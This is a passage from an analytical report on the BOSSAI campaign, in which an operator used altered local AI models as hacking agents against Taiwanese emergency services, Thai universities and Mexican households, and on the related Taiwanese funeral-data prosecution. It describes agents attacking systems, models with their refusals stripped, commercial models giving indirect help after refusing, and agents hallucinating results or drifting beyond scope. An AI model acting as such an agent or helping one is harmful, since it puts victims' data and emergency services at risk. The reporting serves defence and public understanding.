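- Bank SinoPac: EconoTimes' *Bank SinoPac Says Supplier Settings Enabled NT$41.76 Million in Unauthorized Transfers* (2026) appeared on 4 November, the same day as Acronis' report, and calls the bank "a Taiwanese lender". Hackers exploited a supplier's security settings to move money belonging to hundreds of customers. The bank said it had found no trace of leaked personal data, which is the reverse of the BOSSAI case, where the firm lost data and nobody has reported missing money.
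- 袋鼠金融: 謝 (2026), in *與防詐軟體Whoscall同集團 袋鼠金融遭駭*, reports that hackers used automated AI methods to get into this financial services website. They may have accessed the names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses of people who had applied for credit cards or loans. This resembles the BOSSAI case more closely, but 謝 mentions no connection and describes the intrusion as recent on 30 November, almost four weeks after Acronis published. Many attackers now use AI, so the method alone doesn't identify the operator.

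### What the Mexican file contains

The larger Mexican file has about 206,800 home telephone records with names, addresses and postal codes. According to Lagonsin, it covers several cities and affluent neighbourhoods. The operator also scraped roughly 124,000 records from a directory website. The two collections total about 330,800 records, but some households may appear in both.

Scraping on this scale takes little skill. A program loading one page per second would collect 124,000 records in about 34 hours if the site showed one household per page, or in less than two hours if it showed 20.

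The origin of the larger file is harder to explain, because none of the sources that Reyes names (government statistics, postal code lists and telecoms data) includes residents' names in its usual public form. Government statistics describe whole districts, so they could show which neighbourhoods are affluent. Postal code lists match codes to neighbourhoods. The telecoms data may have been the national numbering plan, which shows the area each number belongs to. The ITU (2015), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, published a version for Mexico that gives Mexico City the code 55, Guadalajara 33 and Monterrey 81, each followed by eight digits.

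With these three sources, an agent could decide where to look and check that a number starting with 33 matches an address in Guadalajara, but it could not learn who lives there. Guessing numbers would not help much, because eight digits allow 100 million combinations in Mexico City alone, and a working number doesn't come with a name. The operator must therefore have had at least one more source, unless the telecoms data was something other than the public numbering plan.

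The names most likely came from a telephone directory. Acronis lists phone directories among the campaign's targets, and the operator is known to have scraped at least one. The names could also have come from an older leak.

A more serious possibility is that the data came from a closed register of telephone subscribers. Telecompaper's *Mexico begins latest phase of mobile line registration process* describes a scheme in which the regulator, the CRT, requires people to link every mobile line to official identification. Its records would match numbers to names. But the scheme covers mobile lines, whereas Reyes describes home telephones, and no published account connects the scheme with BOSSAI.

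Some of the names could also be false. Acronis warns that weaker language models are prone to hallucination, especially with large amounts of data. A model asked to merge several lists might attach a name to the wrong address or invent a name to fill a gap. Nobody has said whether Acronis checked a sample of the records against a directory, so the number of real households could be smaller than the 206,800 rows.

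### Whether the file has a victim

The file is arguably a real harm because it did not exist before the operator made it. People can usually search a directory only one entry at a time, whereas a file of 206,800 households, partly from affluent neighbourhoods, gives a fraudster a list of people to call and details that make the caller sound credible. Whether those details were stolen or copied from public pages makes no difference to the person who answers.

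Lists of this size can also be sold. *AI淪為駭客最強助手！* (宋, 2026) reports an unrelated case in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Police say a 38-year-old man built an automated attack system with AI's help, stole more than 230,000 personal records from websites and sold them online. The headline of 台灣大紀元's *男子靠AI工具建自動化網攻系統 竊個資23萬筆賣270萬* (2026) gives the price as 2.7 million, presumably in New Taiwan dollars, or about NT$12 per record. The Mexican file would probably sell for less, because a buyer might be able to compile it from public sources, whereas the Kaohsiung records came from companies' member and customer databases.

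The argument against counting these sources as victims is that the operator may not have broken into anything. If a statistics office publishes a table and the operator downloads it, the office has lost nothing and its security has not failed. If the office counted as a victim, so would every agency that publishes data. The case for counting the directory website is stronger, because a program copied its pages in bulk, probably against its terms of use. But if the site showed those pages to every visitor, copying them was still not a break-in.

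On the present evidence, the file puts many thousands of households at risk but has at most one victim organisation, the directory website.

This assessment could change depending on where the names came from and whether the directory website tried to prevent copying. Some households keep their numbers out of the directory, and if many of them appear in the file, the operator must have used a source that was not public. A program that only loads open pages does what a visitor does, but faster. If the program got around a login, it read data that should have been closed to it, which would make this a case of unauthorized access. Evading a search limit or a CAPTCHA would fall between copying open pages and unauthorized access. The operator's scraping program and the agents' stored conversations should show what happened.

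The distinction also affects what anyone can do about the data. The Taiwanese lender can repair its website and reset passwords, and it can contact its customers because it knows who they are. There may be no Mexican organisation that knows which households are in the larger, compiled file. The directory website could warn everyone it lists, but only someone with a copy of the compiled file could tell people that they are in it.

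### Other Mexican leaks of 2026

Several larger collections of Mexican data made news in 2026, but no published account links any of them to BOSSAI. El Imparcial's *Casi 13 millones de datos personales de mexicanos aparecen a la venta* (2026) and Prensa Libre's *México investiga presunta filtración de 12.9 millones de registros con datos personales* (2026) cover records on sale through Telegram. Diario Amanecer's *Reactivan oferta ilegal de base de datos del 911 y 089* (2026) reports a sale of emergency-call records, which readers could confuse with the dispatch records BOSSAI stole in Taipei. 林's *AI助長網路攻擊規模與速度* (2026) describes AI-assisted thefts from government departments.

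| Data | Size | Reported origin |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI telephone records | About 206,800, plus 124,000 from a directory | Compiled and scraped by the operator |
| Names, addresses, phone numbers and bank data | 12.9 million records | Call centres; the government is investigating databases linked to 13 companies |
| Calls to the 911 emergency line and the 089 anonymous tip line | Ten years of records | State of Mexico; the state government denied a breach in April |
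| Taxpayer, vehicle, property, patient and domestic-violence records | 95 million taxpayer records alone | At least nine government departments, December 2025 to February 2026 |

The government thefts are the easiest to mistake for BOSSAI because they also involved AI, Mexico and personal data. But those attackers used commercial tools (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1), while BOSSAI's operator had to rely on altered local models for most attacks.

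The call-centre records also make it less likely that the BOSSAI file added much danger. A fraudster who can buy 12.9 million records with bank data has little need for a smaller list without bank data, except perhaps to find affluent households or to match the two sets of records by telephone number.

El Imparcial reports that Mexico's anti-corruption ministry, the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno, opened an investigation after it found the call-centre records on offer. No Mexican authority appears to have commented on the BOSSAI file. Nobody has reported seeing that file for sale, so the ministry may not have had the same reason to act.

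## Government systems and the criminal case in Taiwan

BOSSAI's agents targeted several of Taiwan's central emergency systems, but Acronis did not confirm a break-in at any of them. Taiwanese investigators, however, allege that hackers used BOSSAI to get into systems of the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan fire department, and that the stolen data went to funeral businesses. No court has ruled on these allegations.

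### What the agents tried

In addition to Taipei's dispatch system and patient-record platform, The Hacker News lists five targets tied to the emergency services, one of which is a private company.

| Target | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Fire Agency login portal | Tried to guess logins | No confirmed access |
| Emergency management information system | Found an encryption key that the site had failed to keep secret | An administrator's identity exposed, but no confirmed compromise |
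| National disaster-response centre | Ran a scanning tool, which reported a critical flaw | The flaw did not exist |
| Fire departments in five cities | Scanned their systems to identify the software | No confirmed compromise |
| Private supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Logged in with a default password, then tried to take control of the server | Access to 18 or more database tables; the second attempt failed |

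The login portal was an attractive target because it offers single sign-on, which lets staff open several applications with one login. One working password might have given access to all of them. But guessing passwords, even very quickly, rarely works against a site that locks an account after a few wrong attempts or asks for a code from a phone. Neither the portal's defences nor the number of guesses the agents made is public.

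The agents came closer to breaking into the emergency management information system than into any other central system. They found a key that let them read the contents of session cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a user who has already logged in. An agent that read an administrator's identity this way did see information that should have been closed to it. Acronis evidently did not count this as a compromise, which is reasonable, since knowing who the administrator is does not let anyone log in as that person. Depending on how the site works, the key might also help an attacker impersonate a user, so the site's operators need to replace it even if nobody got in.

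The scans of the five fire departments did no direct harm, but they may help an attacker later. Someone who knows which product each city runs can act quickly when a flaw in that product becomes public. The Hacker News does not name the cities, so it is unclear whether Taoyuan is one of them.

Lagonsin also mentions "government portals" among the main targets in Taiwan. These could be the systems in the table or others that the agents only scanned.

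### The dispatch supplier

The supplier is the only one of the five where Acronis confirmed access. The tool it used to manage a database still had the default password for the "root" account, which normally has full rights. Customers are supposed to change this password during installation. Anyone could have looked it up in the product's documentation and logged in.

A root account can usually change and delete records as well as read them. If the database was part of a live dispatch system, an intruder could in principle have altered an address that an ambulance crew relied on. Nobody has reported that the database was live or that anyone changed its records.

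The agents then tried to plant a small program that would have let them run commands on the server itself. The attempt failed, so as far as anyone knows they did not get beyond the database.

The contents of the tables matter more than their number. A supplier's database may hold only invented records for demonstrations, or it may hold copies of real emergency calls or the details its software uses to connect to customers' systems. Real calls would make this a breach of government data, though not of a government system. Connection details could have let the operator into fire departments' systems without guessing any passwords. No published account names the supplier or its customers, or describes the tables.

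### Government systems in Thailand and Mexico

No published account of BOSSAI reports that the agents got into a ministry, agency or other government office in Thailand or Mexico. Springnews and Lagonsin name only universities as the Thai victims. But many Thai universities are state institutions, so some of the three that lost data may legally be part of the public sector.

Nobody has reported a break-in at the Mexican public bodies whose data the operator used for the telephone records. Other hackers carried out the AI-assisted attacks on Thailand's Finance Ministry and Mexican government departments.

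Acronis also lists military systems among the targets. The only publicly described example is a Honduran base, which an agent found and then left alone.

### How the criminal case began

The investigation in Taiwan began with a dispute over a funeral. On 2 September 2026, police in Zhongli, a district of Taoyuan, caught a man surnamed Su. 詹 reports that Su had argued heatedly with a bereaved family, and that the officers who responded searched him and found an illegal drug. According to 報新聞, Su allegedly used the name of an unregistered funeral company, told families that a public authority had assigned him to help them, and charged high fees for services he did not deliver.

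Su also seemed to know about accidents and deaths very early, and the police wanted to find out how. They formed a task force with the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau, under the direction of a Taoyuan prosecutor. After more than two months, the task force concluded that Su had two sources. Three men with technical backgrounds had allegedly broken into the fire services' systems for him. He had also bought a radio programmed with the fire service's channels from a second-hand equipment dealer, and allegedly used it to listen to ambulance dispatches.

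The case is more useful as a check on Acronis's findings because the task force was already tracing Su's information two months before Acronis published anything. The task force also started from a funeral operator rather than a server. Two separate inquiries therefore pointed to attacks on Taiwan's emergency services in the same period.

The searches began on 10 November, six days after Acronis published its report. The report may have led investigators to search sooner, since suspects could learn from it that outsiders had read the operator's files and might then start deleting evidence. No official has said that the report affected the timing.

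### Searches and detentions

The Investigation Bureau published its account on 16 November. According to 張, hackers had used AI agents since April to attack the systems of central and local fire authorities, and had sold the dispatch information to funeral businesses. The Bureau named three suspects by surname, Chang, Lin and Li. They allegedly ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad, which hid where the attacks came from.

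Five people figure in the case altogether:

| Person | Alleged part | Position in mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Funeral operator who used the information | Detained, according to 詹 |
| Chang, 36 | Hacker | Detained |
| Lin, 35 | Hacker | Detained |
| Li, 38 | Hacker | Released on bail of NT$137,000 |
| Yang, 54 | Dealer who sold the radio | Prosecutors asked for detention, without success |

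The official accounts differ in their dates and totals. The Bureau reports searches on 12 and 13 November at eight places in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan, while the police account in 報新聞 describes searches and arrests on 10 and 12 November. Each body probably listed the operations it took part in, which would mean the searches took place on three days.

In November, the police arrested four people (the three alleged hackers and Yang) and summoned two witnesses. The Bureau's figure of three arrests covers only the alleged hackers.

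The number of detentions varies for a similar reason. *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (台灣大紀元, 2026) reports the Bureau's statement under a headline about two detained hackers, and the police also give two. 詹 quotes Wu Ching-yi, a senior prosecutor in Taoyuan, as giving the number as three, and the article names the third as Su. The accounts are consistent because the three detainees are two of the three alleged hackers and the funeral operator.

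The police referred the case to prosecutors for suspected offences under the telecommunications law, the criminal code's provisions on computer misuse and the personal data law. Detention at this stage is usually meant to stop suspects from fleeing, destroying evidence or coordinating their accounts. It is little indication of guilt, and Li's release on bail doesn't show that he played a smaller part. Taiwanese law limits detention before an indictment to two months, with one two-month extension, so prosecutors will have to charge Chang and Lin by about the middle of March 2027 or release them.

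### What the funeral trade wanted

The information was valuable because it came early. The hackers allegedly looked for cases that emergency services label OHCA, for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, which means that the patient's heart stopped before they reached hospital. Most such patients die, so a funeral company that sees this label and a location in a dispatch record can infer that a family at that address will probably soon be bereaved, often before a doctor has declared anyone dead.

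The first company to reach the family has a strong advantage, since few people compare prices in the hour after a death. Su allegedly told families, falsely, that the authorities had sent him. That claim is easier to believe from someone who arrives almost at once, because the family would not expect anyone else to know about the death yet.

Investigators describe the stolen data as real-time dispatch information, with the time, place and type of each call. The Hacker News stresses that the Taipei data consisted of case records, not live ambulance tracking. Both descriptions could fit the same kind of data. A funeral business buying the records would not need to track the ambulance if it received each record within minutes of the call, but day-old records would be almost worthless to it. Nobody has published how quickly the hackers could obtain new records.

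The radio may have filled that gap. It carries reports immediately, but someone has to listen all day to pick out the deaths, while a database can be searched for one type of case. Su may have used the radio for speed and the database to check the type of call and the location. This is a guess, as investigators have not explained why he needed both sources.

It is also unclear who sold what to whom. The Bureau says the hackers sold information to funeral businesses, while the police say Su worked with the hackers. 詹 writes that Su conspired with them from April to win business and that the information was then sold on to the funeral trade, which would make him a partner or reseller rather than just a customer. The published accounts identify no other funeral operator and do not give the price, the number of buyers or the number of families approached.

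Dispatch data had reached Taiwan's funeral trade before. On 3 September 2025, seven months before the alleged BOSSAI attacks began, the public broadcaster for which 詹 writes reported that hackers had broken into Kaohsiung's 119 emergency-call system and colluded with funeral businesses for profit (*高雄119報案系統遭駭 駭客勾結殯葬業牟利*). The report was public evidence, available to fire services and potential thieves alike, that someone would pay for this data.

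The Bureau's searches in November 2026 included homes in Kaohsiung, but no published account connects the suspects with the earlier case. The case is also separate from that of the Kaohsiung man who allegedly sold 230,000 personal records from commercial websites.

### Taoyuan's response

Taoyuan's fire department changed the security of its system connections because of intelligence it received, but it does not say who supplied the intelligence or when. According to 張, the department will keep watching for abnormal logins and log entries, and it is using software that raises an alarm when it detects suspicious behaviour on its computers. It will also block hostile internet addresses and commission regular penetration tests.

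詹 adds that the department plans to change its encryption settings regularly to stop outsiders from intercepting its communications. The plan seems to address the radio more than the hacking. A radio sold to pick up encrypted calls must contain the right settings, and it stops picking them up once the department changes those settings. Changing the settings would achieve nothing if the calls were unencrypted, so the plan suggests that at least some were encrypted.

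These measures are sensible, but the department's statement does not say whether anyone copied its records or how long an intruder had access. 張, 詹 and 報新聞 quote no reply from the National Fire Agency.

Lai Chia-mei, deputy head of Taoyuan's civil affairs department, told 詹 that the city would also penalise illegal funeral operators under the law on funeral businesses. Families can look up licensed companies on the website of the city's mortuary office. Checking there may protect them better than any change to the dispatch system, because fraudsters can also learn of deaths in other ways, such as from hospital employees.

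### Whether hackers entered the National Fire Agency

Acronis found no confirmed access to the National Fire Agency's login portal, but investigators allege that hackers broke into the agency's systems. The two accounts would also differ on Taoyuan if it was one of the five cities that the agents only scanned.

The two accounts may concern different systems. Investigators refer to the agency's "rescue and ambulance information systems" and do not mention the portal. The agency has also developed national software for disaster management, so the emergency management information system where the agents found the key may be one of its own. An attacker who fails at the main login page may also find another way in. Taoyuan's remedy suggests this possibility, because the department changed the security of its system connections, the links through which one system passes data to another. If fire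 departments and the agency exchange dispatch data over such links, a weakness in one link could have exposed the data of both without anyone logging in to the portal. The unnamed supplier is another possible route, but neither Acronis nor the investigators have reported that the hackers used either one.

Timing could also explain the difference. The researchers would have detected a break-in in the spring, before Acronis' 12 days of observation, only if traces of it were still on the server and they recognised them. The hackers might also have obtained a valid password from someone inside the fire service. Logging in with it would have looked normal, and the failed guesses that Acronis found could be attempts to get back in after the password stopped working. This is speculation, but the investigators' comparison of connection records with other evidence could reveal it.

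The allegation may also be too broad. Press statements in the first week of a case often combine several systems in one phrase, and "the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department" could refer to a single system that both use. Different systems or dates seem the most likely explanation, because the police had access to the victims' records and Acronis did not. An indictment should settle most of this, since prosecutors would have to state which system the defendants entered and when.

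The best-documented theft of emergency data involved dispatch records from Taipei, which Acronis found on the operator's server. Articles on the criminal case name only the national agency and Taoyuan, but the Bureau also refers more generally to local fire authorities, so the investigation may still include Taipei's records.

### One operator or three

Acronis is highly confident that BOSSAI had a single operator, based in Hualien City, but the Bureau alleges that three men ran it. The two accounts partly agree on the location, because Hualien is one of the three areas where the Bureau searched homes. The Bureau has not said which suspect lives there.

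羅 (2026) reports in *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團...*, for the Taiwanese news channel SETN, that the hackers called themselves "bossjy". The similarity to BOSSAI suggests the names may be connected, but it doesn't show how many people used either one. Finding "bossjy" as a user name in the operator's files would link the suspects to the server much more firmly than the name BOSSAI does.

Both counts could be right, because Acronis and the Bureau were counting different things. The server data show who gave instructions to the agents. Acronis would not have seen a partner who found customers in the funeral trade, collected the money or rented servers but never instructed an agent. Such a person can still be a member of the group in a criminal case. This explanation also fits the way BOSSAI worked, since one person copying results by hand between agents is easier to imagine than three people doing so at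 once.

Alternatively, three people may have shared one set of accounts. Working hours, writing style and habits in the command history can distinguish users, but much less reliably if they take turns or follow the same notes. Acronis might then have mistaken a small team for one person. The Bureau could also be wrong about one of the suspects, or may have described one suspect's work as joint work. In its statement, the Bureau did not specify what each suspect did.

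A single operator with helpers fits the public evidence best. In that case, Acronis' main point about AI would still mostly hold, since one person would have directed all the agents. If three skilled hackers had shared the work, the campaign would be weaker evidence of what one person can do with AI.

The suspects' connection with the campaign's other victims is much weaker. Radar Digital notes that Acronis' findings do not prove that the three men took part in every episode, and that the authorities have not assigned responsibility for each one. The allegations concern fire-service data and radio calls, and nothing public ties any of the men to the data from the Thai universities, the Mexican telephone records or the Taiwanese lending firm. If the three ran the server that Acronis examined, they would be strongly linked to the other thefts, because it held data from those victims. The computers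 and phones that investigators seized may show whether they ran it.

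## How the targets were chosen, and for what purpose

The operator probably chose which countries and sectors to target, left much of the choice of systems to test to search tools and agents, and shared the choice of which findings to pursue with agents that could drop a target without asking. These choices are the main public evidence of what the operator wanted, because Acronis could not identify a specific goal.

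### Countries and sectors

The Hacker News writes that the operator aimed the agents at the organisations, and no published account describes an agent choosing a country or a sector. The agents went mainly for emergency services, financial firms and government portals in Taiwan, universities in Thailand, and household telephone records in Mexico. Agents searching freely for weak systems would probably have found a similar mix of targets in each country, since badly maintained shops, schools and clinics exist everywhere. The differences suggest that someone gave the agents a separate assignment for each country.

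The evidence doesn't prove that the agents were told to target universities. An agent told only to find easy targets in Thailand might have chosen universities on its own, because they run many old websites and their web addresses share an ending, so a single search can find hundreds of their sites. The agents' stored conversations should contain the original assignments.

Commercial models could have helped choose the targets. A request for a list of a country's universities is harmless in itself. Acronis also found that these models mostly refused to attack but would "aid and abet" in other ways.

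The campaign targeted Taiwan far more than any other country. That makes sense for an operator living in Hualien, who could read what the agents collected and might know who would buy it.

### Systems within a sector

According to Lagonsin, the operator compiled the Thai list using infrastructure search tools. The company behind such a tool connects to millions of internet addresses, records how each one responds, and lets customers search the records. A customer might search for every server at a Thai university that runs an outdated version of a certain program.

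The operator then gave priority to the systems that looked most vulnerable. A first ranking could also use the stored records, which often include software versions.

It is unclear who ranked the targets. Lagonsin credits the operator, while The Hacker News writes as if the agents selected them. Most likely the operator asked for a ranked list and the agents produced it. At one minute per system, a person would have needed about eight hours to go through all 489.

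Ranking by weakness would put a small college with a neglected website ahead of a large teaching hospital with a well-kept one. The three universities that lost data therefore can't conclude that anyone wanted their records in particular.

UT Austin RSOC makes a stronger claim about automated attacks in general. It argues that an attacker no longer has to consider whether a Texas community college is worth an afternoon, "because the afternoon costs nothing". This is only partly true of BOSSAI. An agent could spend an afternoon on a target at little expense, but the altered models were short of computing power and the operator had to read and copy their results by hand. With unlimited capacity, there would have been little reason to rank the Thai systems.

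In Taiwan's emergency services, the operator seems to have chosen systems that might provide a certain kind of data, rather than ranking them by weakness. The agents tried several central government systems, a city's dispatch system and a private supplier. A ranking by weakness would not normally put central government systems near the top.

### Findings and the Honduran base

An agent that found something promising could continue with it, drop it, or mention it in its report. Another agent would take up a reported finding only if the operator read the report and pasted it into that agent's conversation. A target could therefore escape because an agent dropped it or because the operator ran out of time.

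Lagonsin reports that during a search related to Mexico, one agent found a networked machine belonging to the Honduran military and dropped it as outside its scope, meaning the systems the agent thought it was assigned to attack. Acronis describes the target as a military base, one of the "potential lucrative targets" that agents passed over. Its researchers find this ironic because the operator had given the models great freedom and told them not to bother the operator.

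The search concerned Mexico, but the machine was Honduran. A human assistant would probably have asked whether the boss was interested anyway. The agent had instructions not to ask, so it had to guess, and it interpreted the search as limited to Mexico.

The tools may have encouraged this caution. A penetration tester's contract lists the systems the client allows them to attack, and accessing any others can be a crime, so manuals and testing software emphasize staying in scope. A model trained on such texts, or running inside such software, may apply the rule even when there is no client. Abliteration would not necessarily remove this habit, because it suppresses refusals, and this agent accepted its task but limited its scope.

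Acronis assumes that the operator would have wanted the base. The campaign's targets included military systems, which supports that assumption. But the machine could have been a public website with nothing worth stealing, and an attack on the armed forces may bring a more determined investigation than one on a university. The agent may also have misidentified the owner, since the models often invented findings.

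Loose instructions can also produce the opposite error. Acronis warns of "scope drift", in which an agent gradually moves beyond its assignment. For example, an operator might ask for databases belonging to Mexican telephone companies, one of which keeps its customer records on a rented server in Texas. Given the same instruction, an agent that defines its scope by location would skip the server, while one that defines it by ownership would attack it. A third might move on to the hosting company's other customers, none of whom are Mexican.

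Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same agent could decide differently on a second run. The base's administrators were lucky, and they can't count on the next agent making the same decision.

An operator is unlikely to notice when an agent wrongly drops a target, because the decision may take up only one line in a long conversation that nobody reads, whereas an attack on the wrong system produces a report. The operator may well have learned of the Honduran machine from Acronis.

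### What the operator wanted

According to the summary of Acronis' report, it is unclear whether the operator had any goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, "presumably to monetize the activity", but the introduction refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". Lagonsin reports that Acronis found no clear political or ideological motive and considered financial gain most likely. Investigators in Taiwan allege a narrower business, selling dispatch data to funeral companies.

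| Target | Sale to funeral businesses | Resale or fraud | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's emergency dispatch data | Fits closely | Possible, but with few obvious buyers | Possible |
| Thai administrators and students | Doesn't fit | Fits | Possible, but weak |
| Taiwanese lender | Doesn't fit | Fits | Possible, but weak |
| Mexican households | Doesn't fit | Fits, especially the affluent areas | Possible, but weak |
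| Military systems | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Fits |

The funeral trade explains why the agents tried so many routes into the emergency services. It would not explain a theft of Taipei's patient archive, since a company looking for people who died that day has no use for records from 2018. Acronis' summary reports a theft of medical data, although its detailed account describes that archive only as exposed. The funeral trade also doesn't explain the targets outside the emergency services. 詹 writes that the hackers used the automated system specifically to steal live dispatch data on cardiac arrests. If that refers to everything BOSSAI did, it conflicts with what Acronis found on the server, which included a list of Thai students that would be no use for finding bereaved families in Taoyuan. More likely, it describes only the part of the campaign that the investigators were looking into.

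Two details suggest the purpose was fraud or resale. The larger Mexican file covers affluent neighbourhoods, and there is little reason to select households by wealth except to profit from them. Someone also found that a mobile payment service accepted bank cards with the wrong security code, a flaw useful mainly to card thieves. Online shops and gambling sites, both on Acronis' list of targets, also hold payment details.

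Nobody has reported a sale of the data or a fraud that used it, which counts against this explanation. The lack of reports is weak evidence, though, because sellers of stolen data seldom reveal how they got it, and people who receive a scam call can rarely trace it to a particular leak.

Espionage fits the military and government targets, and intelligence services do collect personal data in bulk. But the data taken from the Thai universities concerned administrators and students, with no mention of research. The instruction not to bother the operator also fits espionage poorly, since a spy would presumably want to hear about a military base immediately. Acronis' summary uses the phrase "persistent campaigns" but not the word "espionage", so the introduction may use that word loosely for any secret collection of data. The Hacker News files its article under "Cyber Espionage", perhaps following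 Acronis' wording.

Another possibility is that the operator collected whatever the agents could get and planned to look for buyers later. This would explain the ranking by weakness and the odd mixture of victims, but it would explain almost any other mixture equally well. It also doesn't explain the persistence against Taiwan's emergency services.

The evidence best fits an operator who deliberately pursued the dispatch data for a particular use, and elsewhere used the agents to gather personal data that was easy to get and might be worth something. This assumes that the people accused of selling the dispatch data also ran the server that Acronis examined, which no court has established.

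### Three other campaigns

Security companies described several other campaigns with AI agents in 2026. Three of them show different ways of choosing targets.

In the case Unit 42 published on 30 July, the AI did much of the choosing. An operator in Zhuhai, China, sent a task over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 servers and identified one running a vulnerable version, but failed to break into it. The agent then judged Langflow too rare to be worth more effort. It compared how widely ten families of products were installed and switched to n8n, a program for automating routine work.

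An infrastructure search tool listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them and checked the software version on roughly 40. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowed the search to save computing power. Three servers had vulnerable versions, but none offered the public upload form the attack needed.

The same operator had more success with manual attacks than with the AI. Besides the three thefts through Citrix NetScaler, the operator executed commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a data analysis program. The operator also targeted a government body in Malaysia for several days and hid the source of the later attempts. Unit 42's total of more than 460 targets includes both manual and AI attempts, so it doesn't measure the AI's failure rate. UT Austin RSOC's summary counts three victims and leaves out the 11 Marimo servers.

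Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes a much less selective campaign. A Chinese-speaking criminal group had a text file of about 170,000 web addresses, which it split into 17 files of about 10,000 each to scan them faster. The group scanned web servers with PentestGPT, an AI tool for penetration testing, and used it to break into at least one website. Talos found affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam but gives no total.

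Besides stealing data, the group made money from search engine fraud, misusing other people's web servers to push chosen sites up the search results. Almost any web server with a reasonable reputation can be used for this, which explains the group's long list of targets. BOSSAI's operator had no comparable single use for both student records and Mexican telephone numbers, so the breadth of that campaign is harder to explain.

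On 3 September, the security firm Hunt.io described a more selective operator in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry, government and education systems in mainland China, and the archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties. Software called SecFlow split the operator's short objectives into tasks for specialised AI agents, which shared their files.

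Hunt.io confirmed three compromises. The deepest was in the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator created a privileged account there and took documents that included patient information, along with 822 staff account records. The other two compromises were of an AI platform for education and a university's campus-card system.

SecFlow's agents also made the opposite mistake from the one in the Honduran case about which findings to pursue. One agent's unsupported claim of success stayed in the shared material, and the system kept assigning work based on it even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed. The operator's written procedure required control tests before an agent could accept a finding, but the rule alone did not prevent the error.

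| Campaign | How the targets were picked | Size of the target list | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Operator set the direction; search tools and a ranking by weakness in Thailand | Hundreds of organisations | Data or access at about 10 organisations |
| Case described by Unit 42 | Agent chose products and sampled servers; operator chose others by hand | More than 460 attempted targets | Data from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 servers, all by hand |
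| Case described by Cisco Talos | Bulk list of web addresses | About 170,000 addresses | Servers in five countries; no total |
| Case described by Hunt.io | Selected organisations, divided into tasks for agents | No total; six countries | Three compromises |

These figures don't support a ranking by success. The operator Unit 42 reported on stole data from at most 0.7% of the targets, or got some result at about 3% if each Marimo server counts as a separate target. BOSSAI's success rate is about 40% of the 25 or so organisations that the agents attacked or took data from, but no more than about 5% of all those on the operator's lists, if "hundreds" means at least 200. The rates depend just as much on what counts as one target. The operator Hunt.io reported on scanned whole blocks of 256 addresses at an Afghan telecoms company, which could count as one target or as several hundred.

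Some victims may also be unidentified. Unit 42 found signs of attacks on an unknown number of machines listed in a file the operator had deleted.

People carried out the sustained effort against particular victims. One operator, for example, spent days on the Malaysian government body. BOSSAI combined sustained effort with the broader approach, pursuing Taiwan's dispatch data by several routes while targeting whatever looked weakest among Thai universities.

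Even this pattern comes from an unusual group of attackers. Researchers found the other three campaigns through directories that the operators or their agents had left open to the internet, and they read BOSSAI's files on the operator's server. Operators who secure their servers better may choose their targets differently and would be much less likely to appear in a comparison like this one.
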